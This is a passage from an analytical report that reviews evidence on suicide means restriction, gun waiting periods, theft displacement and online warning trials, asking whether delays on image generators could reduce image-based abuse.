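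Authorities tend to build barriers after a run of deaths, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat without them, but not by 91%. The ten reviews of jumping sites agree, but they draw on only 22 studies between them, so they are not independent confirmations. Many of those studies cover the same few places, and all were done in high-income countries.

Steeg and colleagues cite an analysis by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) that pooled seven studies. Its best estimate is that deaths at other sites rose by 46% (ratio 1.46, interval 0.84 to 2.54). The increase is not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove there was no displacement, because the data fit anything from a 16% fall to a 154% rise.

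The effect of such a rise depends on how many deaths the other sites had before. In the NICE review, restricted sites averaged 3.16 deaths a year without the measures and 0.72 with them, a reduction of 2.44. Suppose the other sites around a typical bridge had a combined two deaths a year before the barrier. A ratio of 1.46 would then mean 0.92 extra deaths a year, offsetting 38% of the reduction. A ratio of 2.54 would mean 3.08 extra deaths, more than the barrier prevented, and a ratio of 0.84 would mean 0.32 fewer. The result is therefore consistent with no displacement, complete displacement, or anything in between.

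Shin and colleagues (2025) narrowed this uncertainty in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* by gathering 17 studies that counted deaths at other sites. Most studies concerned bridges, and a few concerned cliffs or railways. The pooled results for measures that only restricted access were as follows.

| Deaths counted | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
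|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| At sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| All suicides by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Suicides by other methods | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.22 |
| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83 to 1.14 |

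An earlier review by some of the same researchers found a 44% increase in jumping deaths at other sites. Too and colleagues attribute this mainly to one study of a barrier in Toronto. When the Toronto researchers later added more years of data, they no longer found a change at other sites. Data from the first years after a restriction can evidently be misleading in either direction.

The new figures make it unlikely that large numbers of suicides moved to similar sites. Dividing Too and colleagues' raw totals by years of observation gives about four fewer deaths a year at each restricted site. Other sites of the same type had about three deaths a year before the restrictions, so even a 29% rise, the top of the interval, would add fewer than one death a year and offset less than a quarter of the reduction.

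Some people may have gone to different types of site instead, but the data are too noisy to tell. Those sites had about 12 deaths a year per study, so a 19% rise would add more than two a year, over half the number the barrier prevented. However, the raw total at those sites fell from 1,197 deaths to 1,026 over almost equal periods, and most studies did not adjust for population growth, which makes any increase look larger than it is.

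The figure for all suicides can't show whether barriers lower the total either. In some of the places studied, the method used at the bridge accounted for only about 5% of suicides. A 23% fall in those deaths would reduce the total by about 1%, which is too small to detect with an interval from 0.83 to 1.14. The 23% fall is good evidence that not everyone goes to another site.

Too and colleagues suggest two reasons why people don't move to another site. They may know a place by reputation and not think of others, or the place may have a personal meaning that no other site shares. Both reasons fit Cornish and Clarke's theory that people switch only if the alternative offers what they wanted. Someone who uses an image generator because it is the quickest has no such attachment to it.

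### Why a review of controlled studies found less

Shank, Smolenski and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means*, reached a much more cautious conclusion. They screened 8,522 studies and included only the 36 that followed both people affected by a restriction and a comparison group over the same years. Most concerned firearms, where stricter rules were associated with a small reduction in suicide deaths, if any. Results for other methods were sparse, mixed or inconclusive.

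The two reviews differ partly because a strict rule on comparison groups excludes much of the evidence that impressed Steeg and colleagues. When a whole country changes its gas supply or bans a pesticide, nobody in that country is left unaffected to serve as a comparison. The rule also excludes simple before-and-after studies of a single bridge. A comparison group helps separate the effect of a restriction from a decline that was already happening, but a review that requires one will contain few studies of the most thorough restrictions.

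They also cover different measures, but they agree on firearms. Steeg and colleagues too describe the effects of gun restrictions as small, and note that many households own several guns and that ownership data are poor. A law that makes it harder to buy another gun leaves those guns in the house, whereas the change in the gas supply eventually reached every kitchen.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from better study design and how much from weaker measures, because the most complete restrictions mostly have before-and-after studies, while partial ones have more of the controlled studies. The gun results may be the closer guide for friction in image generators, since most of the means stay within reach. The gas and pesticide results suggest what might be possible if every convenient tool changed at once.

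### Whether suicidal crises are short

Means restriction is often explained by the idea that suicidal crises pass quickly. Sarchiapone, Mandelli and colleagues (2011), in *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, set out the argument that an obstacle delays an attempt until the period of greatest risk is over. This argument applies the hot-and-cold account of impulsive acts to suicide, and supporters of cooling-off delays need this part of the evidence most.

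Citing studies that ask survivors about timing, *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* states that people often decide to attempt suicide with very limited planning and act within minutes to an hour. Recalled timing is weak evidence because survivors describe the event afterwards, when distress, injury or a wish to explain themselves may have changed what they remember. Researchers also can't interview those who died, who may have planned for longer. The timing depends on what counts as the decision. A person may think about suicide for months and then make the final choice in ten minutes. A short delay would then interrupt the final choice but not the months of thinking.

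In a 1978 study, the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is strong evidence against the belief that anyone who is stopped will find another way.

Seiden's study is weaker evidence about how long a crisis lasts. It recorded whether people eventually died by suicide, and someone can survive several more crises. Another person, not just an obstacle, had stopped the people in the study, and some may have had treatment or family support afterwards. They may also have been less certain than those who died. Nobody randomly chose whom to stop, so the 94% can't be credited to the interruption alone.

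The falls in deaths after a restriction don't settle the matter either. Lim and colleagues list three ways a restriction can help: it can make an attempt less likely, delay it, or lead to a less lethal method. Only the second depends on the crisis passing, and the Sri Lankan hospital records point largely to the third. The bridge studies are a cleaner test, but they also give reason to doubt that most of these decisions take only minutes. Too and colleagues cite Australian data in which over 70% of people who died at frequently used sites lived more than five kilometres away, so many of them had probably held the intention for at least as long as the journey took.

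## Offline cases where the means stayed available but took longer to get

Locked cabinets for dangerous products and waiting periods for guns slow a purchase but still allow it. This is friction in the strict sense, so these measures are closer parallels to a delay on an image generator than pesticide bans or bridge barriers are. The main cases are charcoal in East Asia, painkillers in Britain and guns in the United States. Research on theft adds evidence about acts that harm other people.

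### Charcoal in locked cabinets

Charcoal burning rose from 2% of suicides in Hong Kong in 1998 to over 26% in 2003. In *Restricting the means of suicide by charcoal burning* (2010), Yip, Law and colleagues tested a small obstacle to buying charcoal in one of two neighbouring districts, each with about half a million people. From July 2006 to June 2007, 40 shops belonging to five retail chains in Tuen Mun took barbecue charcoal off their shelves and locked it away. Customers had to ask an assistant for it and waited about ten minutes on average. Shops in Yuen Long went on selling it as usual. Nobody announced the trial, and managers told shop staff that the change was purely administrative, so publicity can't explain the results.

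| Suicides (rate per 100,000) | Year before | Trial year |
|---|---|---|
| Tuen Mun, charcoal | 21 (4.3) | 10 (2.0) |
| Tuen Mun, other methods | 67 (13.6) | 50 (10.2) |
| Yuen Long, charcoal | 16 (3.0) | 23 (4.3) |
| Yuen Long, other methods | 51 (9.6) | 43 (8.1) |

Charcoal suicides in Tuen Mun fell by about half, and suicides by other methods fell too, so there is no sign that people switched methods. But the numbers are small. If the true rate had not changed, 31 charcoal deaths would still split at least this unevenly between two years about 7% of the time. A few people switching methods would also be undetectable among 50 or 60 deaths.

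Yip and colleagues attribute Tuen Mun's better result mainly to the charcoal measure, but the counts support this only in part. Tuen Mun had 28 fewer suicides in the trial year, and 17 of that drop came from methods other than charcoal. Either something else was lowering suicide there or the year before had been unusually bad. Charcoal accounts for most of the gap between the two districts, 18 deaths out of 27, but seven of those 18 come from a rise in charcoal deaths in Yuen Long. The trial also compared only one district with the measure to one without it, and the researchers did not choose the districts at random.

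New Taipei City in Taiwan, with 3.9 million people, adopted the same measure in May 2012. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Restricting Access to Barbecue Charcoal for Suicide Prevention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared the next 20 months with the 40 months before, using Taipei City and Kaohsiung as controls. The charcoal suicide rate in New Taipei fell by 37%, from 6.2 to 3.9 per 100,000, or by 30% after they adjusted for trends. The rate for other methods changed little, from 12.3 to 11.9, and total suicides fell by about 12%. They estimate that the measure saved 91 lives.

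That estimate depends on which city New Taipei is compared with. Charcoal suicides also fell in both control cities, by about 27% in Taipei and 11% in Kaohsiung on the raw counts. The measure prevented about 105 deaths if New Taipei would otherwise have followed Kaohsiung's trend, but only about 38 if it would have followed that of neighbouring Taipei. Chen and colleagues suggest that publicity about the programme may have reduced these suicides in Taipei too, in which case 38 is too low.

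Publicity is a problem for the whole study. In Hong Kong nobody knew about the trial, but Taiwanese newspapers and broadcasters covered the New Taipei programme widely and often sceptically. The city also put leaflets about mental health in the shops and encouraged assistants to look out for distressed customers. Some people may have stayed away because they had heard about the hurdle, and others may have received help. Even in Hong Kong, customers had to speak to someone as well as wait ten minutes, and a progress bar involves no such conversation.

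The Taiwanese results fit Cornish and Clarke's idea that people switch only when an alternative suits them. Chen and colleagues cite interviews in which more than half of the survivors of charcoal attempts said they had not considered another method. Charcoal suicides fell in every group except men over 65, possibly because their intentions were firmer.

Hong Kong never extended its measure to the whole territory. According to Chen and colleagues, the chains' managers worried about space and lost business, although the trial had reduced charcoal sales only slightly. A company that sells image generation has a similar reason to resist delays, because they also slow down every honest customer.

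### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998 Britain limited packs of paracetamol to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Anyone could still buy more by visiting several shops, so the law added effort without removing access. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that paracetamol deaths in England and Wales had fallen by 43% compared with the earlier trend, or about 765 fewer deaths in 11 years. Other researchers doubted that the law caused the whole fall, because deaths from some drugs without new pack limits fell over the same period.

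A limit on the size of medicine packs is closer to a rate limit than to a delay. It doesn't slow the first purchase, but it reduces how much a household has on hand during a crisis, which helps because the danger of an overdose depends on the amount taken. The harm of an abusive image depends much less on quantity, so a daily cap on images lacks this advantage, except against people who produce images in bulk.

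### Waiting periods for guns

A gun waiting period is a required delay between buying a gun and taking it home, usually two to seven days in the American states that have one. Waiting periods are the largest real-world test of a cooling-off delay, although many states combine them with background checks, which stop some buyers altogether.

Economists usually estimate the effect of a waiting period by "difference-in-differences", which compares the change in deaths in states that adopted or dropped a wait with the change over the same years in states that did neither. If gun deaths fall by 10% in states that adopt a wait and by 4% in states that don't change their laws, the estimated effect is a drop of roughly 6%. The comparison removes permanent differences between states and nationwide swings, but not the effects of anything else that changed in the adopting states at the same time.

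The federal Brady Act partly addresses that problem. It imposed a five-day wait on handgun sales by licensed dealers from February 1994 to November 1998. Nineteen states had a wait in those years only because of the Act, so their own legislators did not choose the timing.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) studied every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014 and found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7 to 11%. In the Brady years alone, the reductions were 17% and 6%. Non-gun homicides did not change significantly, so there was no sign that people switched to other weapons.

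The suicide result held up less well than the homicide result when Luca and colleagues allowed each state to follow its own long-run trend. The fall in gun homicides stayed between 12% and 18%, but the fall in gun suicides shrank to between 1% and 4% and was no longer statistically significant with full controls. Suicides without a gun rose by about 5%, and total suicides did not fall. If these estimates are right, people who could not get a gun at once mostly used another method.

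Edwards, Nesson and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018). They counted any legal delay, including the time it takes to get a permit, and found 2 to 5% fewer gun suicides, no significant rise in other suicides, and no effect on homicide. They too allowed for separate state trends.

Arnold and Priestley (2025), in *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, used county rather than state data from 1991 to 2019 and found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. Guns account for slightly more than half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides would lower the total by about 2.6% if nobody switched methods. On these rounded figures, suicides by other methods replaced perhaps a quarter of the prevented gun suicides.

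Two studies from 2026 report larger effects. In *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, Powell (2026) estimates that handgun suicides in Wisconsin rose about 30% after the state repealed its 48-hour handgun wait in June 2015 (p = 0.046). A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other states chosen to track a state before a change, so that the gap afterwards estimates the effect. Wisconsin is hard to match because its handgun suicide rate was often higher than in any of the eight comparison states, so Powell also builds synthetic versions of other states that include Wisconsin. The 30% figure averages these comparisons, and only a tenth of the weight comes from comparing Wisconsin directly with its own synthetic version. Powell reports no results for other suicide methods, so the study can't show whether people switched to them.

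Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, followed counties from 1959 to 2019 and found 12% fewer gun suicides after states adopted a waiting period. Two other results are reasons for caution. After states repealed a waiting period, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Easier access to guns should not increase suicides by other methods, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states. They also report a fall of 0.92 gun suicides per 100,000 people overall and 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. These figures can't both be correct on the same scale, because white people are most of the population.

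| Study | Gun suicides | Other or total suicides | Gun homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 7–11% lower; 1–4% with state trends | Total lower, but not with state trends | 17% lower; 12–18% with state trends |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2–5% lower | No significant rise in other methods | No significant effect |
| Arnold and Priestley | 5% lower | Total 2% lower | Not studied |
| Hadah and colleagues | 12% lower after adoption | No rise in other methods after adoption | Not studied |
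| Powell | Handgun suicides 30% higher after repeal | Not reported | Not studied |

A wait can interrupt only people who would buy a gun shortly before using it, so their share of gun suicides puts a rough ceiling on how many deaths cooling off can prevent. In an earlier draft of their paper, Edwards and colleagues cite research in Tennessee and Washington, where about 5% of people who died by gun suicide had obtained the gun within the previous two weeks. In New Hampshire, at least 8% had bought or rented it within a week. A fall of 2 to 5% fits these shares much better than a 12% fall after states adopt a wait or a 30% rise after one repeals it. The larger changes are hard to explain by cooling off alone, though a wait might also gradually reduce how many people own guns.

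If 5 to 8% of gun suicides involve a new gun and a waiting period prevents 3% of all gun suicides, it prevents about two-fifths to three-fifths of the deaths it could affect. It can't prevent most gun suicides because the gun is already in the house. RAND (2026), an American research organisation that spent a decade reviewing gun policy, reports that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. A wait on an image generator would apply to every request on that service, so it could affect a much larger share of the abuse there. It would not affect someone using an open-weight model already on their computer, which is the nearest equivalent to a gun already in the house.

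The studies disagree about whether longer waits help more. In their draft, Edwards and colleagues found no extra benefit from waits of a week or more, which makes sense if most crises pass within 48 hours, but they warn that their comparison of lengths relies on changes in only a few states. Hadah and colleagues found that each additional day helped. The shortest gun wait in the draft's data is two days, so neither result is much evidence about delays of minutes or hours. Only the charcoal studies tested delays as short as the queues on image generators.

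### The conflict over homicide

Homicide matters more than suicide for this comparison because the person at risk is someone other than the one who has to wait, but the findings of the gun studies conflict most on homicide.

Studies of waiting periods for gun purchases conflict partly over which states had one. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, by Ludwig and Cook, was the first major study of the Brady Act and found no significant effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues argue that it misclassified several states, for example by treating some that already had a waiting period as newly covered. They changed the coding for 16 states and found a 17% fall in gun homicides over the Brady years. But Edwards and colleagues also accounted for earlier state waiting periods and still found no significant effect on homicide.

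The timing of the laws may have distorted both results. Edwards and colleagues tested whether past homicide rates predicted which states would adopt a delay. The rates did so in 12 of 27 versions of the test, and states with more homicide were less likely to adopt one. Researchers could wrongly credit the delay if homicide in the adopting states was already falling for other reasons, or miss a real benefit if it was temporarily low and about to rebound.

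The 17% estimate also looks high. Edwards and colleagues cite a figure that about 80% of criminal offenders get their guns through secondary or illegal markets, which a dealer's waiting period doesn't cover. If the same is true of people who kill, waiting periods would have to prevent nearly every gun homicide by the other 20%. Some state laws cover private sales, and slower legal sales might eventually reduce the supply to other buyers, but 17% still looks high.

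Koenig and Schindler (2023) found a smaller, more believable effect in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, which studied a six-month national surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchase, apparently because fewer people bought on impulse, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower than in other states. They also report that the lower sales coincided mainly with fewer impulsive assaults, and they point to less domestic violence. However, the draft by Edwards and colleagues found no effect on killings by intimate partners.

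Reviewers have given waiting periods cautious support. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate". *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, which covers six classes of gun law including waiting periods, found that the effects of individual policies were generally small and very uncertain. In its final review, which covered 207 studies, RAND was more confident that permit-to-purchase laws reduce homicide. A permit takes time to get, but the state can also refuse it, so that effect can't be attributed to friction alone.

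Based on these studies, it is fairly likely that delaying access to guns reduces gun suicides by a few percent, and plausible that it slightly reduces homicides. The studies aren't enough evidence to use 17% as a forecast for any other kind of harm to other people.

### When an alternative is fifty miles away

Arnold and Priestley also found that when a state had a waiting period, suicides fell in its counties more than 50 miles from a state without one. Counties within 50 miles had no statistically significant fall, probably because people there could still get a gun quickly across the border.

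Their paper estimates that if every state without a wait had adopted one, there would have been about 870 fewer gun suicides in 2019, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025). About 740 of the prevented deaths would have been in the states that changed their laws. The other 130, or 15%, would have been in places that already had a wait but were within 50 miles of a state that didn't. The data archive behind ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) gives the same policy conclusion, that a regional or national rule would work better than separate state ones.

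The result suggests that the type of alternative matters. Arnold and Priestley's overall figures imply that relatively few people who faced a wait switched to another method, but those near a border may have switched to another shop. A second image generator is similar to another shop in that it offers much the same product without the wait, and it is much easier to reach than a shop 50 miles away.

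A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and border counties may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. Death records don't show where people bought their guns. Federal law bars dealers from handing a handgun directly to a buyer from another state, so quick purchases across state lines would have to involve rifles, shotguns or private sellers.

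In the charcoal studies, many small shops in New Taipei ignored the measure and neighboring Taipei City had no restriction, yet charcoal suicides still fell. One explanation is that people compare the wait with the trouble of avoiding it. They may drive an hour to avoid a five-day wait but are unlikely to cross town to avoid a ten-minute one. If that is right, a delay on an image generator will push more users to another tool as it grows beyond the time needed to find and learn one. For someone who already has a second app open, switching could take less than a minute.

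### Theft and displacement

In 1980 West Germany began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. The fines were not meant to prevent theft, but a passer-by who wanted to ride away on an unattended motorcycle now needed a helmet or risked being stopped at once. The criminologists Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott reported in 1989 that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986.

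Car thefts rose by about 6,000 over the same six years, which would offset only 6% of the fall in motorcycle thefts even if every extra theft was displacement. Bicycle thefts ended lower than they began. In the first three years, to 1983, motorcycle thefts fell by about 35,000, while car thefts rose by 18,000 and bicycle thefts by 57,000. Someone who looked only at those years could have concluded that thieves had switched vehicles, but the increase in car thefts later shrank and the increase in bicycle thefts disappeared.

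The helmet rule shows that a trivial requirement can stop many opportunistic acts against other people. The effort of getting a helmet may not explain the whole effect, because riding without one also made a thief conspicuous to the police. The closest equivalent on an image generator might be a login that identifies the user, which takes a moment and removes anonymity.

Guerette and Bowers's review of crime prevention found displacement in 26% of its checks. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved to nearby places with the amount prevented, the amount that moved was usually smaller.

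The 26% figure is the share of checks that detected any displacement, and a check can count whether 5% or 95% of the crimes moved. The simple model's *s* is the share of blocked acts that move elsewhere, so the review can't be used to estimate *s* for image generators.

### Carrying the evidence over to image abuse

In these studies, obstacles that a determined person could easily get round, such as having to ask a shop assistant to unlock a cabinet or visit a second pharmacy, were followed by fewer deaths. This pattern supports the analogy with image and video generators because it suggests that friction can work even when users can get round it. Anger at other people can also be short-lived. Luca and colleagues cite a study by Card and Dahl, who found that domestic violence rose by 10% after the local American football team unexpectedly lost. If some abusive images are made in similar moments,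 a delay could prevent them for the same reason it prevents some suicides.

The suicide cases differ most from image abuse in who gets hurt. Suicide prevention relies on the person's own interest in surviving, but someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate harms another person and may never regret it. This makes friction less likely to work, and the disputed homicide results are a better guide here than the suicide results. But friction is also easier to justify for image generators because it protects someone who never agreed to the risk, whereas a waiting period meant to prevent suicide restricts people for their own good.

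Image abuse is also repeatable, since a person stopped today can try again tomorrow and one who succeeds can make 50 more pictures. Suppose a wait stops 60% of attempts and someone has five separate impulses to make an image of the same woman. On average the wait prevents three of the five images, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all five is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Repetition therefore makes friction less effective at keeping people from becoming victims at all than at reducing the number of images. The woman is barely better protected if most of the harm comes from the first image, but the reduction matters much more if each picture adds harm, as in a campaign of harassment.

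Nearby alternatives weaken the case for delay more clearly. A shopper in Tuen Mun had to find another shop, and a gun buyer might have had to drive for an hour, but an image user can open another site in the same browser. If only one generator adds a delay, its users are in a position like that of people in the border counties, where Arnold and Priestley could not detect a benefit. If all the popular tools add one, the delay would be more like a waiting period far from any border. The remaining protection would come from users who don't know the alternatives, don't trust them, or want something only the first tool offers, such as an audience on X.

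Finally, as the comparison with pesticide bans showed, image abuse has no counterpart to surviving an attempt. Guns have the highest fatality rate of any method, about 90%, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, so people who switch from a gun to another method are more likely to survive. Gun studies that count deaths therefore make friction look more effective than it would be for images. The charcoal results are less affected by this problem. According to Chen and colleagues, the other common methods in New Taipei were more lethal than charcoal, so most people who switched to them would have appeared in the death counts. Others may have switched to less lethal methods and survived, and the death records would not include them.

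## Experiments with warnings, prompts and sharing limits online

Researchers working with a website can randomly choose which users face an obstacle, and they can count thousands of attempts instead of a few dozen deaths. Online trials can therefore be more precise than the charcoal and gun studies. They are also closer to image abuse, because most of the acts they try to prevent harm someone else.

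The main weakness of these experiments is that the obstacle is usually a written message. It could stop someone by making them pause, by telling them that the act is illegal, harmful or watched, or by adding an extra step. A plain queue on an image generator would only make them pause.

### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

In February 2021 Twitter, now X, began a six-week trial of a prompt for people about to post an offensive reply. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), who all worked for Twitter at the time, describe the results in *Reconsidering Tweets*. When a classifier flagged an English-language reply as probably offensive, a box showed the user the text with options to post, edit or delete it. Users could post the reply unchanged with one click, without waiting, and saw at most two prompts a day.

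Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users to either receive the prompt or not. Prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The prompt did not significantly change the total number of replies.

Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revisions that the researchers read closely, 37 were less offensive than the original, 23 had no real change, 18 only disguised a swear word and three were worse.

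The experiment used the same classifier to select replies for prompting and to count offensive replies at the end. A user who hid a swear word behind asterisks could have lowered the count without being any less abusive. A rough calculation suggests that such disguises do not explain the result. Per prompted user, there were about 0.17 cancelled replies, about 0.15 replies that outside annotators judged harmless after editing, and about 0.12 fewer new offensive replies. Together these slightly exceed the 0.40 difference between the groups. On these figures, about three-quarters of the effect came from users cancelling or editing replies when prompted, and the rest from their writing fewer offensive replies afterwards.

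Katsaros and colleagues also expected prompted users to delete fewer posts, reasoning that the prompt would catch things people later regret. Deletions did not change, but this is weak evidence about regret. Users deleted about 18 posts each, for many reasons, so even if they would have deleted every reply that the prompt prevented, the difference would have been too small to detect.

Twitter's prompt appears after the user has written a reply, and the user then decides whether to send, edit or cancel it. Two of the three accounts of delay support showing a prompt at that point. An image generator could show one after the user submits a request and before it produces the picture. But editing can't make a request for a fake nude of a classmate acceptable, as it can an insulting reply, so the 9% who cancelled are a better guide to image abuse than the 22% who edited.

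### Warnings on a decoy pornography site

Jeremy Prichard, a law professor at the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues studied people seeking sexual images that were illegal or close to it. They built a functioning fitness website for men and put fake pornography adverts on it. Some visitors who clicked an advert went straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site. Others first saw a full-screen warning that they had to dismiss. The researchers counted how many in each group clicked "enter" on the entrance page, which led only to a maintenance notice. Visitors did not know they were in a study.

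Two of the three trials used adverts for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look younger, as a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of automated messages on internet users*; Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*). The third trial is closer to the abuse of real people's images (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022, *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*). Its advert offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman.

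| Trial | Bait | People | Entered without a warning | Entered after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Barely legal" pornography | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
| 2022 | Free pornography in return for a picture of a woman | 528 | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| 2024 | "Barely legal" pornography | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

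These effects are much larger than Twitter's, probably partly because the warnings raised the possibility of a crime, while Twitter's box only asked people to reconsider. The visitors may also have been less committed to going ahead. They had clicked an advert on a fitness site, and some of those in the 2022 trial may have wanted free pornography without having any picture to upload. Nobody shared a picture in that trial, which measured only willingness to enter a site where people share such pictures.

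In the 2022 trial, 45% of the people who saw the text warning left at once, but this figure overstates the warning's effect. Of those who continued, 78% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of the controls who reached the same page, because the warning had partly removed people who would have turned back one page later anyway. A fair measure is the share of people who finally entered, which was 17 points lower in the warning group than in the control group.

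That trial also had very uneven groups, of 102, 177 and 249 people. A fair three-way draw would put about 176 in each and would almost never produce a split like this. Prichard and colleagues attribute it to their randomising algorithm. More probably, the odds were unequal from the start or some groups lost more records than others, for instance when the researchers deleted repeat visits. If records went missing unevenly, the groups may have differed in more than the warning. The other two trials had more even groups and also found large effects, so the general result does not depend on this one.

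CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime-prevention programmes, gives these warnings its top rating, "Effective". For the 2021 trial, it considered only the most successful of the four messages, which said that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest. A warning that a company writes itself may not work as well.

### Warnings on live sites

The decoy trials measured a single click. Pornhub, Google and a dark-web search engine have shown warnings for much longer to people searching for sexual images of children. All three go beyond friction by also blocking or filtering the material, so a user who ignores the warning still doesn't get it.

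Pornhub began showing British users a warning in February 2021 when their search terms suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that directed them to a helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined about 4.4 million warnings and found that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered one never triggered another.

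The 82% is a weak measure of deterrence because the evaluation had no comparison group and no data from before the warning began, so it can't show how many people would have searched again without it. Some of the listed terms, such as "young teen", are ambiguous, and many people who typed one might never have typed another even without the warning. Others may have concluded that Pornhub didn't have what they wanted.

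The chatbot gives a somewhat better test because Pornhub switched it off for most of July 2023. The table shows how many searches triggered a warning in each July.

| Month | Chatbot | Searches triggering a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Not yet introduced | 101 |
| July 2022 | On | 80 |
| July 2023 | Off | 88 |

The rise in 2023 went against a falling trend, which is some evidence that the chatbot worked. But Pornhub also changed the wording of the warning in May and June that year. After the chatbot returned in August, the rate was not significantly different from the rate before its launch, although August alone is a small sample. The evaluation supports at most a modest short-term effect.

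Google shows a box above the search results when someone appears to be looking for sexual images of children. In February 2025, it replaced a version about reporting illegal material with one about the consequences of searching and where to get help. Google's study, *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new box with about 372,000 in five countries that never had a box.

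The new version reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), relative to the change in the comparison countries. The estimate was 5.6 points when the researchers used only European countries. Both estimates compare the new wording and links with the old ones, so the effect of having a box at all could be larger.

The counts also include people with innocent reasons to search. About five weeks after the change, the gap between the groups shrank, apparently because news of a Danish politician's arrest led curious people in the comparison countries to search for related terms.

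On the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, the wording of warnings affected whether people sought help but had no detectable effect on searching. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested nine messages on Ahmia, a search engine that blocks sexual searches and shows a warning instead. Ahmia rotated the messages daily for 70 days and chose among them at random on every tenth day. On the random days, 12% of people who saw a neutral message clicked through to help. The most effective message, about harm to children, raised this to roughly 20%.

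The share of searches that triggered a warning did not differ reliably between messages, or between the 70 days of the campaign and the 70 days before it. The before-and-after odds ratio was 0.92 (interval 0.75 to 1.13), which is compatible with a fall of up to about a quarter. Because Ahmia can't identify individuals, the researchers could not check whether someone who saw a particular message searched again. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that earlier measures had already cut these searches by more than half, which may have left mainly people who are harder to deter.

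### Telling the pause, the message and the effort apart

A trial can isolate one of the three effects only if its groups differ in that respect alone. The groups in the comparisons above differed as follows.

| Comparison | Pause | Extra step | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: prompt or no prompt | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Decoy site: warning or no warning | Differs | Differs | Differs |
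| Decoy site: one warning or another | Same | Same | Differs |
| Google: new box or old box | Same | Same | Differs, along with layout and links |
| Dark web: one message or another | Same | Same | Differs |

Every clean comparison in these trials isolates the effect of the message rather than that of the pause or the extra step. The best evidence is therefore about the message, which a plain delay doesn't have.

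The 2021 decoy trial gives a rough idea of how much of a warning's effect might remain without a persuasive message. All four warnings opened with the same sentence and needed the same click, but each then mentioned a different risk: possible harm to the viewer, possible harm to the women shown, police tracing of internet addresses, or possible illegality. The weakest warning increased the share of people who turned back by 11 percentage points, and the strongest by 25. If the weakest wording had no effect, the interruption and the click would account for 11 of the 25 points. But each group had fewer than 100 people, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that the effects of the harm messages were not statistically reliable, so the interruption and the click could have contributed almost nothing.

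In the 2024 trial, messages that offered help worked about as well as one that threatened consequences, and adding a picture made no difference. People may have needed only a signal that the site was dubious. A generator's queue doesn't give that signal if everyone has to wait, whatever they request.

The recent online trial *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention* held the enforced pause constant by showing every message, including the control text, for at least 30 seconds. To measure the effect of the pause itself, researchers would need to show everyone the same text and vary the wait, letting some people continue at once and holding others for 30 seconds or ten minutes. A separate group could get an extra click with no text and no enforced wait. A generator company could run these comparisons on its own service.

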